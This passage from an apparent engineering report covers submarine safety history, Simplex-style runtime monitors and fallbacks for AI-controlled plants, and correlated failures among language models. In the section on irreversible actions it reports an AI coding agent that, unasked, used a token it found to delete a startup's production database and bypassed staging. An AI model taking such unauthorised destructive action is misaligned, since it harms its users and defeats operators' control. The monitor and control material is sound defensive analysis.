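The Navy limited how deep the Scorpion could go to compensate for the missing equipment. The squadron commander told the court of inquiry that the boat's other blow systems were more than adequate at the permitted depth. The court agreed and found that the missing SUBSAFE work had nothing to do with the loss. Bradley thinks that flooding, perhaps through the trash disposal unit, could have reached the battery and started a chain of failures the crew could not stop. A former Scorpion officer, writing in Proceedings' *Re* (1998), dismissed Bradley's article as speculation built on questionable sources.

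Sullivan told Congress that the evidence on *Scorpion*'s loss pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have mitigated, but the Navy's own investigations were less conclusive. According to Cox, the court listed a torpedo accident first among the possible causes but reached no definite conclusion, and neither did the engineers who later studied photographs of the wreck. The Naval History and Heritage Command's official ship history, *Scorpion VI (SSN-589)*, still describes the cause as a mystery.

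The Scorpion could be counted against the programme, because the Navy had the rules and chose to put off applying them. The record would then be one loss in about 6,300 submarine-years, and the 95% upper limit on the loss rate would be about 0.075% a year, not much higher than before. The more useful lesson is that for five years after the Thresher was lost, the Navy knew what a submarine needed in order to recover and still sent some to sea without it.

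### When crews had to recover

Only real emergencies show whether a submarine's recovery system works, because a submarine that never floods provides no evidence either way. Few such emergencies are public.

On 8 January 2005 the San Francisco hit an undersea mountain about 360 miles south-east of Guam. It was travelling at maximum speed, 525 feet down, according to the Navy's investigation summary in Marine Link (2005). The mountain was missing from the chart the crew was using, but other charts on board showed a hazard there. A crewman with a broken arm triggered the emergency blow within seconds, according to *USS San Francisco* (2005) on the personal blog Hasty Ruminations. *Pride Runs Deep* (Stroop, 2016), a Navy article, reports that damage to the forward ballast tanks slowed the ascent, and that the crash caused 97 injuries and one death. gCaptain, a shipping news site, describes a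 desperate struggle to get the boat to rise. The boat returned to Guam, and after the Navy rebuilt its bow with parts from another submarine, it served until 2016.

An article reposted by the Submarine Industrial Base Council, a suppliers' group, credits SUBSAFE with the boat's survival. The group has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. SUBSAFE does not try to prevent navigation errors, yet the crew could still recover from one. The recovery was a close call because the accident damaged the tanks needed for it.

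The Connecticut hit an uncharted underwater feature in the western Pacific on 2 October 2021. *Command Investigation of the Apparent Striking of a Submerged Object* (Cavanaugh, 2021) records what followed. The submarine surfaced at 6:19. The crew tried to lighten it by pumping water out of its tanks, but the pumps moved no water. At 6:23 it had almost stopped and was sinking again. A minute later it was at 74 feet and still sinking, and the captain ordered an emergency blow. The crew got the pumps working at 6:30 and removed about 45 tonnes of water. Forty minutes later the motor controller of one pump, which had a known fault, overheated and caught fire.

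In this case the ordinary method failed, but the emergency one was available. Eleven people were injured, and Cavanaugh concluded that the accident could have sunk the ship. Almost four years later, the Connecticut was still out of service and due to return in 2026 (Trevithick, 2025, *Submarine USS Connecticut Severely Damaged In Pacific Crash To Return To Service*). Recovery saved the crew and the boat, but the Navy went years without one of its three submarines of that class.

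Cox lists two other narrow escapes without saying whether the boats had certificates. In 1969 the Chopper lost electrical power and ended up almost vertical, with its bow at 1,011 feet, below its test depth of 400 feet. The crew surfaced it, but the dive had strained the hull so badly that the Navy retired the boat four days later. In 2002 a fire on the Dolphin led to partial flooding, but all 43 people aboard survived.

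The public record has two clear cases of crews on modern nuclear submarines using the emergency blow to save the boat, and it worked both times. This is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that works only 22% of the time would still succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Neither case involved a burst pipe at test depth, the emergency the Navy had in mind in 1963. Confidence that a crew could survive that has to come from design and testing, because the accident record contains almost no evidence about it.

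Using a recovery system can also do harm. In February 2001, the submarine Greeneville was demonstrating an emergency blow near Oahu when it surfaced under the Ehime Maru, a Japanese fishery school's training ship. The Ehime Maru sank in ten minutes, killing nine people, including four high school students.

### Lapses that sank nothing

By the mid-1980s the Navy had gone more than 15 years without losing a submarine, and discipline had slipped. NAVSEA ordered a full evaluation of SUBSAFE in 1984 and set up the independent safety and quality assurance office the following year. The office's audits found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and several components covered by the programme broke down. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior experts to investigate further, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made their work more urgent. According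 to Sullivan, the reviews found complacency "fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements.

There were no losses before, during or after the reviews, so the loss count alone would not have shown any problem with SUBSAFE. The Navy found the decline by checking the work and taking failed components seriously, even though nobody had died.

SUBSAFE's checks missed a much longer failure at Bradken, a foundry company in Tacoma that was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarine hulls. The Navy required tests of the steel's strength and toughness to ensure it would hold in circumstances such as a collision. Elaine Thomas, director of metallurgy at the foundry's laboratory, falsified the results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry cast for the Navy. The castings were meant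 for 30 submarines, and the fraud lasted 32 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). It came to light in 2017, so it must have begun around 1985, the year the Navy created its independent safety office.

A laboratory employee exposed the fraud in May 2017 after noticing altered test cards. Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but suggested they were not the result of fraud, which delayed the Navy's investigation. The company paid $10.9 million to settle the government's civil claims and agreed to overhaul its quality controls (Department of Justice, *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations*, 2020). Thomas went to prison for 30 months. By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the risk, including 50,000 hours of engineering work,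 and was monitoring some of the substandard castings in service.

None of those submarines sank. Their hulls may have had enough margin to tolerate weaker steel, or they may never have met the conditions that would have tested it. But part of the evidence for their safety was false for three decades, and objective quality evidence protects a crew only if somebody verifies it.

The latest outside review, the Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026), is more reassuring. It looked at three Virginia-class submarines and judged the Navy's oversight effective. In June 2023, the New Hampshire's squadron rated the boat's SUBSAFE programme below standards and found six deficiencies, two of which needed immediate correction. The crew dealt with all six on time, and a check before the boat next sailed found no urgent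 work outstanding.

In that case the system caught a lapse and fixed it, but the evidence is limited. The inspectors chose submarines that happened to be in port, read four maintenance work packages from two of them, and otherwise relied heavily on the Navy's own audits. Headquarters audits of the office that manages in-service attack submarines produced 15 findings of noncompliance in 2024 and 2025. By April 2026 the office had resolved all but one, a failure to keep serialised records properly.

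## The point of no return: when recovery is still possible

When the Connecticut's captain ordered an emergency blow in 2021, the submarine was sinking, but it was only 74 feet down and the blow worked. The Thresher reached a point, before its hull collapsed, after which nothing the crew did could have saved it. Other operations can also reach a point where no harm has happened yet but the fallback can no longer prevent it. Guaranteeing recovery requires knowing where that point is and switching to the fallback before the operation reaches it.

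A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the operation out of harm from that point, even under the worst disturbance allowed for. This is stricter than requiring that nothing has gone wrong yet. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall ten metres away hasn't hit anything, but its brakes cannot stop it in time. The same state can be recoverable with a fast fallback but not with a slow one.

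### Computing the recoverable states

Control engineers describe an operation by its state x, a list of numbers such as levels, pressures and valve positions. The state changes according to the controller's command u and a disturbance d, such as a surge of inflow, which the controller cannot choose:

rate of change of x = f(x, u, d).

The margin ℓ(x) is negative when the operation is in a harmful state and zero or more otherwise. For a tank that overflows at 5.0 m, the margin is 5.0 m minus the water level.

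Now suppose the fallback takes over in state x, and the disturbance does its worst within the agreed limits. The number that matters is the smallest margin the operation ever reaches:

V(x) = minimum of ℓ(x(t)) over all later times t and all allowed disturbances.

If V(x) is zero or more, the operation stays out of harm and x is recoverable. If V(x) is negative, at least one allowed disturbance leads to harm despite the fallback.

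Theorists usually ask what the best possible fallback could do. It would choose its commands to keep the smallest margin as large as possible:

V*(x) = maximum over commands, minimum over disturbances, of the smallest ℓ(x(t)).

The states where V* is zero or more form the viability kernel. Outside it, no fallback is guaranteed to prevent harm. The kernel can be empty, and *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) points out that nobody can then guarantee safety under the worst disturbance.

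Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the standard method for finding the kernel, works backwards from harm. It starts with the states that are already harmful, then adds every state from which the disturbance can force harm within one time step, whatever the controller does. The next round adds the states from which the disturbance can force the operation into that larger set, and so on. In symbols, with V₀ = ℓ and x′ as the state one step later:

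Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of Vₖ(x′) }.

The unsafe set typically stops growing after a while, according to *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026). The states still outside it are recoverable.

Checking every combination of values can take too much computing. If an engineer divides each quantity into 100 values, a tank described by its level and valve position has 10,000 combinations. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes an F-16 fighter using eight quantities, which would produce 100⁸, or 10 million billion, combinations.

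They use a cheaper method. From the present state, a computer simulates the fallback for a fixed time T. The state counts as recoverable if the simulated path stays within every limit and ends somewhere the fallback can stay safe indefinitely:

min{ h_b(x(T)), smallest h(x(t)) for t between 0 and T } ≥ 0.

Here h is the margin to the limits, and h_b is the margin inside the region already known to be safe. This method finds fewer recoverable states than the full calculation because it considers only one pre-programmed manoeuvre. Its result is still more useful to a plant operator, because the plant has to recover with the fallback it has.

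### The Simplex design

Simplex is a design that lets an untrusted controller run a dangerous process while a simple trusted controller stands by. A monitor switches control between them. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists pacemakers and avionics among its early uses.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a common switching rule. The monitor uses the state's maximum rate of change to calculate how far it could move before the next check. If that could take the operation out of the recoverable set, the trusted controller takes over immediately.

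If the operation starts in a recoverable state, it will be recoverable at every check. If the monitor leaves the AI in charge, the state will still be recoverable at the next check, because the monitor has allowed for the largest possible move. If the monitor switches to the trusted controller, that controller keeps the state recoverable. The same argument then applies at each later check.

The proof does not depend on how the AI behaves. The guarantee holds even if the AI is badly out of date or under an attacker's control, provided the AI can act only through commands that the monitor can block. Engineers can therefore install a new version of the AI without repeating the proof. They need evidence about the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which together are a much smaller system to certify than the AI.

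Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend this approach for AI because nobody knows with much confidence how a learned model will behave in a particular case. Their example is the nuclear reactor, whose protection system relies on a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity and doesn't need the details of the core. They object that the AI safety frameworks they examined rely on adjusting the model itself, which they liken to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

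Engineers therefore have to be able to verify the monitor. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. In a Simplex design, this warning would rule out a language model as the monitor or the fallback, though one could still be the untrusted controller.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) relaxed some of these requirements in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showing that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. This approach requires trusting the checking program instead of the fallback.

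Like the limits on Google's cooling AI, Simplex does nothing about poor performance that stays within bounds.

### A tank with two fallbacks

Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of a tank that overflows at 5.0 m. With the valve fully open, the water rises at up to 0.01 m per second. The AI could fail at any moment and leave the valve open, so how high can the water get before the fallback has to act?

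An automatic fallback takes 10 seconds to react, during which the water rises 0.10 m. Its valve then closes at a steady rate over 20 seconds. Inflow averages half the maximum during that time, so the water rises another 0.10 m. Because the water rises 0.20 m in total before the valve is shut, the fallback must begin reacting by the time the level reaches 4.8 m.

In general, if the tank overflows at height H and the water rises at rate r, then

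latest level = H − r × (reaction time + closing time ÷ 2).

Suppose the fallback is a person who needs 300 seconds to respond and reach the valve, then closes it at a constant rate over 120 seconds.

| | Automatic fallback | Human fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 10 s | 300 s |
| Rise during reaction | 0.10 m | 3.00 m |
| Closing time | 20 s | 120 s |
| Rise during closing | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
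| Latest level for acting | 4.8 m | 1.4 m |

The AI can fill the tank to 96% if the automatic fallback is there to prevent an overflow, but only to 28% if the person is. An alarm at 2 m would come too late for the person to prevent an overflow, even though the tank still looks far from full. A slower fallback requires tighter limits on the AI, even if the person never makes a mistake and always arrives within 300 seconds, which real operators may not do.

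The figures above assume that the monitor measures the water level continuously. If it checked every second, the automatic fallback would have to act at a level 0.01 m lower. If it checked every five minutes, which is how often Google's cooling AI reads its sensors, the water could rise 3.0 m between checks, and the fallback would have to act by the time the level reached 1.8 m.

Recovery is harder if the tank must not run dry either. Suppose the AI also controls the outlet, the water can fall as fast as it can rise, and the fallback takes as long to stop the outflow as the inflow. The automatic fallback can then prevent both failures from any level between 0.2 and 4.8 m. The person must get the alarm at or below 1.4 m to prevent an overflow, and at or above 3.6 m to keep the tank from emptying. No level meets both conditions, so the person's recoverable set is empty. More training would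 fix this only if it made the person more than 100 seconds faster.

The operator could slow the process down instead. If a narrower inlet pipe halved the maximum filling rate, the overflow alarm could sound as late as 3.2 m and still leave the person enough time to respond. The pipe limits the flow whatever the AI commands, but the plant can no longer fill the tank quickly when it needs to.

### Monitors in use

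The best evidence that such a monitor can work comes from fighter aircraft. Pilots who black out or become disoriented sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground, and these crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Since 2014 the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the untrusted controller, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the system's recovery manoeuvre as an example of a safety controller.

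According to an account in Air Force Magazine, Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map to continually calculate a recovery path. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

The F-16 received six warning systems before Auto GCAS, and none changed its accident rate. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and conscious pilots got so many early ones that they ignored them or turned the systems off. In test flights, pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers set Auto GCAS to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, so it would seldom interrupt a pilot who still had the aircraft under control.

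A monitor that takes over from a plant's AI unnecessarily every week will probably end up disabled, which is a good reason to switch close to the edge of the recoverable set. But switching late leaves little room for error. It works on the F-16 because the manoeuvre is fast and engineers know very well how the aircraft responds.

Lockheed Martin helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, and its page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company's head in Israel gave the same count in December 2026 when she announced a sale to the Israeli air force, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s saved by a simpler version that acts at a preset altitude. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic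 Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions.

The saves are persuasive because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground has few other ways to survive. But a list of saves doesn't give a success rate, since it leaves out any crash the system failed to prevent. None of the saves involved an AI flying the aircraft.

Singletary and colleagues tested a more flexible monitor, Guardrails, on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Auto GCAS takes over completely, but Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

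command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command.

The weight λ is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable set. The fallback is a level 180-degree turn. Over five flights, the aircraft completed all 14 test points while the pilot tried to break through altitude limits and a virtual fence. In one test, the aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet.

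In some tests, the force on the pilot exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the commanded force, but the real aircraft overshot the command, which the simplified model didn't predict. The aircraft also bobbed near the altitude floor as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the fallback.

The aircraft can fly under AI control, but a human flew it in these tests. A pilot told to attack the limits is a decent stand-in for a misbehaving AI. A well-behaved AI may be harder for the monitor to handle in another way, because an optimiser runs close to a limit whenever that saves money. If electricity is cheap at night, an AI told to cut costs may fill the tank to just under 4.8 m every night, where human operators would have stopped at 4 m. Small errors in the model would then matter every day instead of occasionally.

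Newer research extends these monitors to learned controllers. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies one to AI-assisted motor racing, where the monitor changes an action only if that action would compromise future safety. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes the least restrictive version, in which the fallback acts only when the system is about to leave the safe set.

For robots whose behaviour is hard to write down as equations, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes how to learn the calculation from data. One program learns to keep the robot safe while another learns to disturb it, and together they train an estimate of V. The monitor lets the robot's normal controller act as long as the estimated worst-case value of the next state is zero or more. This makes the method usable on systems far too complicated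 for a grid. But a learned estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, just like the AI it supervises, so an operator who relied on one would again be trusting a model's track record.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A monitor can detect a tank filling before it overflows, but deleting the only copy of a database makes an operation unrecoverable in a single command, with no gradual change to detect. Designers therefore have to require a check before the command runs or make the command reversible in advance.

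In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder says the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Nobody had told it to delete a database. According to Railway, which hosted the data, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that a deletion would help (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). It found an access token on the user's computer and sent Railway one delete command. The token happened to give access to the whole account.

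Railway already had a safeguard against mistaken deletions. When a person deleted a storage volume on its website, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. But its interface for programs deleted volumes immediately, so the agent, which worked much faster than a person, had no time to correct a mistake.

The backups seemed to be gone too. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, they were on the same volume as the live data, and PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site.

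PocketOS could not have counted on that. Earlier the same month, another customer had asked for help with a volume deleted through the same interface. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Operators must be able to plan on a recovery path, so a copy that the host may not be able to retrieve does not qualify.

Railway's first remedy was delayed deletion. Since about 1 May 2026, volumes deleted by programs have also stayed recoverable for 48 hours, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). The loss is now more like the tank example than an instant one, because the operator has 48 hours to notice the deletion and reverse it. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until Monday morning, the data is gone.

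Delaying deletion can cause problems. In the thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer could not restart a service because the deleted volume still counted towards their storage limit. They asked for a way to force the deletion and learned that customers had none. This was annoying, but if such a command had been available, an agent in the same position might well have used it and removed the protection the delay provides.

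With staged changes, the system collects the proposed changes, shows how they differ from the current setup, and applies nothing until someone approves them. Railway offered staging too, but the agent bypassed it by using the programming interface directly. Staging protects an operation only if the AI cannot make changes any other way. It also depends on the reviewer reading the changes, which gets less likely when an agent proposes hundreds a day.

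A known good copy is a saved version that somebody has restored and checked, kept where the AI's credentials cannot alter it. Restoring it loses any data recorded since it was made, so an operator who makes daily copies can lose up to a day of data. Operators also have to keep copies for longer than it takes to notice a problem. If an AI slowly corrupts maintenance records and nobody notices for 30 days, an operator who keeps only the last week of daily copies will have no clean one. The same applies to copies of a plant's control settings and of the AI model itself.

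Abdelwahab's rule is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". It works well for data but less well for physical processes. A water works can restore last week's dosing settings in minutes, but that doesn't remove the excess chlorine from water that has already left the plant. An operator also can't delay every risky action, because a circuit breaker that waits 48 hours to isolate a fault is useless. If nobody can reverse a physical action, the operator has to check the command before it runs or withhold access from the AI. Railway, for example, offers tokens that work only in a test environment. If the agent had found only one of those, it could not have accessed the live database.

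### What the guarantee assumes

The proof behind Simplex is sound, but it applies to a mathematical model of the plant. The tank's figure of 4.8 m depends on the assumptions that the water rises by no more than 0.01 m per second, the sensor is accurate and the valve closes in 20 seconds.

If a second pump starts by mistake and doubles the inflow, a fallback that acts at 4.8 m lets the water reach 5.2 m. If the valve has stiffened and takes 60 seconds to close, the water also reaches 5.2 m. If the sensor reads 0.3 m too low, the tank is already overflowing when the fallback acts. To allow for all three problems at once, the fallback would have to act at a reading of 3.9 m. Each allowance narrows the range of water levels in which the AI can operate, so someone has to decide how large the safety margin should be.

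The Guardrails flight tests rested on a similar assumption, since their model of the F-16 left out wind.

A faulty sensor can also make the monitor dangerous. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor wrongly showed that the aircraft was pitched too steeply, and two airliners crashed. Bloomfield and Rushby blame the safety requirements, which did not account for that sensor failing. They attribute all modern aircraft accidents caused by system failures to similar mistakes in deciding what the system must withstand, and none to software that failed to meet its requirements. If plants are similar, the proof is the part least likely to be wrong.

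Limits on disturbances are hardest to justify when there is an attacker. Engineers can estimate the worst storm from decades of weather records, but a limit that covers only natural disturbances does not account for an intruder who opens a valve and falsifies the level reading at the same time.

The monitor and the fallback must also be running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if both execute correctly in every control cycle, and that an operating-system fault that crashes either one breaks the guarantee. *S3A* describes a version that moves them to a separate chip, so they keep working if the AI's computer crashes.

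## Choosing a fallback that does not fail with the AI

A fallback that runs on its own chip can still fail along with the AI. A power cut can stop both, and if the fallback reads the same faulty sensor as the AI, it will act on the same wrong number. An operator therefore has to know what a fallback shares with the AI before relying on it. The choice of fallback also depends on whether the operation can stop.

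### Operations that may stop and operations that must go on

A taxi service can use stopping as its fallback because a parked taxi endangers nobody, although passengers then have to travel some other way. In November 2026, Waymo suspended its driverless taxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area during flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Days later it announced another pause before the next storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

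A taxi that is already moving cannot safely stop just anywhere. If its AI fails on a busy road and the taxi stops in its lane, another car may hit it, or it may block an ambulance. Its safe state is stopped at the kerb, so something other than the failed AI has to drive it there.

Other operations have no safe state they can enter quickly. An aircraft in flight is not safe until it has landed. On a power grid, generation has to match demand from second to second, and a large mismatch can make protective devices disconnect generators and customers until whole regions lose power. An intensive care patient whose ventilator stops may suffer brain damage within minutes. If an AI is running one of these operations, switching it off without a substitute would itself cause an accident.

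Many operations fall in between, because they can live off a store for a while:

time available = amount in store ÷ rate of use.

Suppose a city uses 260,000 cubic metres of water a day, the full capacity of the Hwaseong works, and its reservoirs hold 65,000 cubic metres of treated water when full. If the works stop, full reservoirs can supply the city for six hours. That is long enough to call in extra staff, so a slow fallback will do. But if the reservoirs are only a third full when the AI fails, the city has two hours. The operator has to plan for the lowest reservoir level it allows, and an AI that saves money by storing less water also shortens the time for recovery.

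Halting an AI is therefore only part of recovering from its failure. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is useful for a company that trains models, since a training run can stay paused for days without endangering anyone. If the same model had left the valve open on the tank in the earlier example, the water would rise 35 centimetres before the output stopped and keep rising afterwards, because the valve would still be open.

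### Four kinds of fallback

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, classifies British financial firms' dependencies on AI by what could replace it. A dependency is substitutable if another model or supplier could take over in an acceptable time, degradable if the service could continue with people or fixed rules, and irreducible if nothing could replace the AI. These categories are for services that firms have to keep running, but physical plants can often shut down as well.

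| Fallback | What it needs | How long it can last | Service it keeps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe shutdown | A safe state, and equipment that reaches it without the AI | Indefinitely, unless the stopped plant needs cooling or other support | None | Operations that must go on; many units stopping at once |
| Conventional automation | Maintained controllers, trustworthy sensors, up-to-date settings | Weeks or more in ordinary conditions | Most, at lower efficiency | Conditions its rules don't cover |
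| Human operation | Enough trained people, working displays, time to act | Hours with the people on shift, longer with relief crews | Depends on how many tasks return at once | Tasks too fast for people; sudden surges in demand |
| Second AI | A separate model, computer and supplier | As long as the supplier supports it | Nearly all | Situations that defeat both models |

The best shutdown devices need no computer. For example, a spring can close a valve when the power fails. Engineers still have to decide which position is safe, since a fuel valve should usually close and a cooling valve should usually open. They also have to consider what else the shutdown will stop. On the submarine Thresher, an automatic shutdown protected the reactor but left the sinking vessel without propulsion.

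Conventional automation can often keep a plant running at an acceptable cost. If Aramco's gas plant went back to its old control and lost the 10% to 15% savings in steam and amine, it would use about 11% to 18% more of them than it does with the AI, which is expensive but not dangerous. But a fallback that looks automatic on a diagram may need a person. At the ENEOS plant, operators adjusted two valves every 15 minutes before the AI took over, and they would have to do so again if the plant returned to conventional control.

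Operators can also lose this fallback through neglect. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitor its payments with a learned model, then decommissions the rules. A critical service now has an irreducible dependency on the model, which a review of the model's accuracy would not reveal. A plant can lose its fallback more gradually. If it installs a larger pump and adjusts only the AI, the old controller still has the settings for the previous pump.

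CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that every process run with AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when to do so. Setting the thresholds in advance helps with slow drift, because otherwise the staff on duty have to decide how much drift is too much.

Human operation is the fallback that companies can most easily claim without having. Shelby calls it "fictional" if the firm has decommissioned the manual process or let it deteriorate. A bank that uses an AI assistant for customer queries can fall back on its contact centre only if the centre still has enough staff for all the calls. But the better the assistant works, the more idle the centre looks, and the stronger the case for cutting it. The remaining staff may also have lost the skills they need to take over.

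A second AI avoids the staffing problem and keeps nearly all the service running. It works best when the first AI is unavailable, for instance because its supplier has an outage or withdraws the model. Shelby recommends connecting AI models through a common interface so that a firm can switch suppliers. The second model must run on different infrastructure, since two suppliers may rent computers in the same data centre. But if the first AI is acting wrongly, a second one may well do the same.

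An operator can also use several fallbacks in order. A water works might switch from the AI to conventional dosing, then to manual dosing at half the flow, and finally shut down and supply water from its reservoirs while they last. Each step maintains less of the service, so it should depend on fewer systems. The shutdown, as the last resort, should work without a cloud connection.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

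Two systems fail independently if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. In that case,

P(both fail) = P(AI fails) × P(fallback fails).

If the AI and its fallback each fail 1 time in 100 when needed, such as in a storm, and their failures are independent, both will fail in 1 storm out of 10,000.

A common-cause failure is one event that disables both. Suppose 10% of each system's failures are of this kind. With p as the chance that either system fails and β as the shared fraction, a simplified formula gives

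P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²
= 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)²
= 0.001081,

or about 1 in 900. The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. Although only a tenth of each system's failures are shared, they account for more than nine-tenths of the cases in which both fail.

For simplicity, the formula assumes that both systems have the same failure rate, that a shared cause always disables both, and that all other failures are independent. In practice, a shared cause may disable only one system, as when heat stops one computer but only slows the other. The 10% is also an assumption. At 1% the result would be about 1 in 5,000, and at 50% about 1 in 200.

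Even so, the formula shows the value of reducing shared failures. If engineers eliminated every other failure, both systems would still fail together 1 time in 1,000. Adding a third system vulnerable to the same shared causes would also leave the chance of all of them failing together at about 1 in 1,000. Reducing the shared fraction from 10% to 1% would make total failure about five times less likely than either of those changes would.

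With these numbers, the fallback fails 1 time in 100 overall, but about 11 times in 100 when the AI has failed. Tests on ordinary days would suggest the lower rate, but the higher rate applies when the operator needs the fallback because the AI has failed.

Engineers can't measure β for a new plant by waiting for double failures, so they have to look for particular causes of such failures. At a water works, they can list everything the AI and the fallback each need to dose coagulant, then compare the lists. A second cloudiness sensor and a battery for the fallback controller each remove one shared item. The AI and the fallback still both need the dosing pump, so the works needs a spare pump as well.

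### Do different AIs make different mistakes?

Engineers had the same hope for ordinary software decades ago. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each independently wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

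In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of programmers. Models from several companies, writing in three languages, produced 48 programs that passed a first check. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

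Redundancy still helped in Ron and colleagues' experiment, where letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, so voting was a much smaller improvement over a typical program. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, the same as the number of joint failures within each of the three languages.

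*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the possible benefit such voting achieves, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have provided, and less than 30% when the same model had written all three. Using five programs instead of three barely changed the proportion. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

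These results also apply to conventional fallbacks, because AI now writes so much software. If a coding agent writes the rules for a backup controller from the same specification that engineers used for the AI, both systems may contain the same misunderstanding. The backup would look independent because it runs without AI.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another set with more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

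That last finding means better models may not make better backups for each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two models each cut their failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, but the shared fraction of their failures doubles from 10% to 20%. By the formula above, the chance that both fail falls only from about 1 in 925 to about 1 in 985. Kim and colleagues measured how often models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, which is not the same as β.

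Their measure is more relevant to using a second AI to check the first. If both give the same wrong answer, comparing them won't reveal the error. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their errors as correct when it made the same ones. Checking the models' confidence may not reveal shared errors either. In a small exploratory sample, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

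Adding more models and taking a vote doesn't reliably prevent shared failures. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared a vote of 15 models with the best single one. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, which let wrong answers win the vote.

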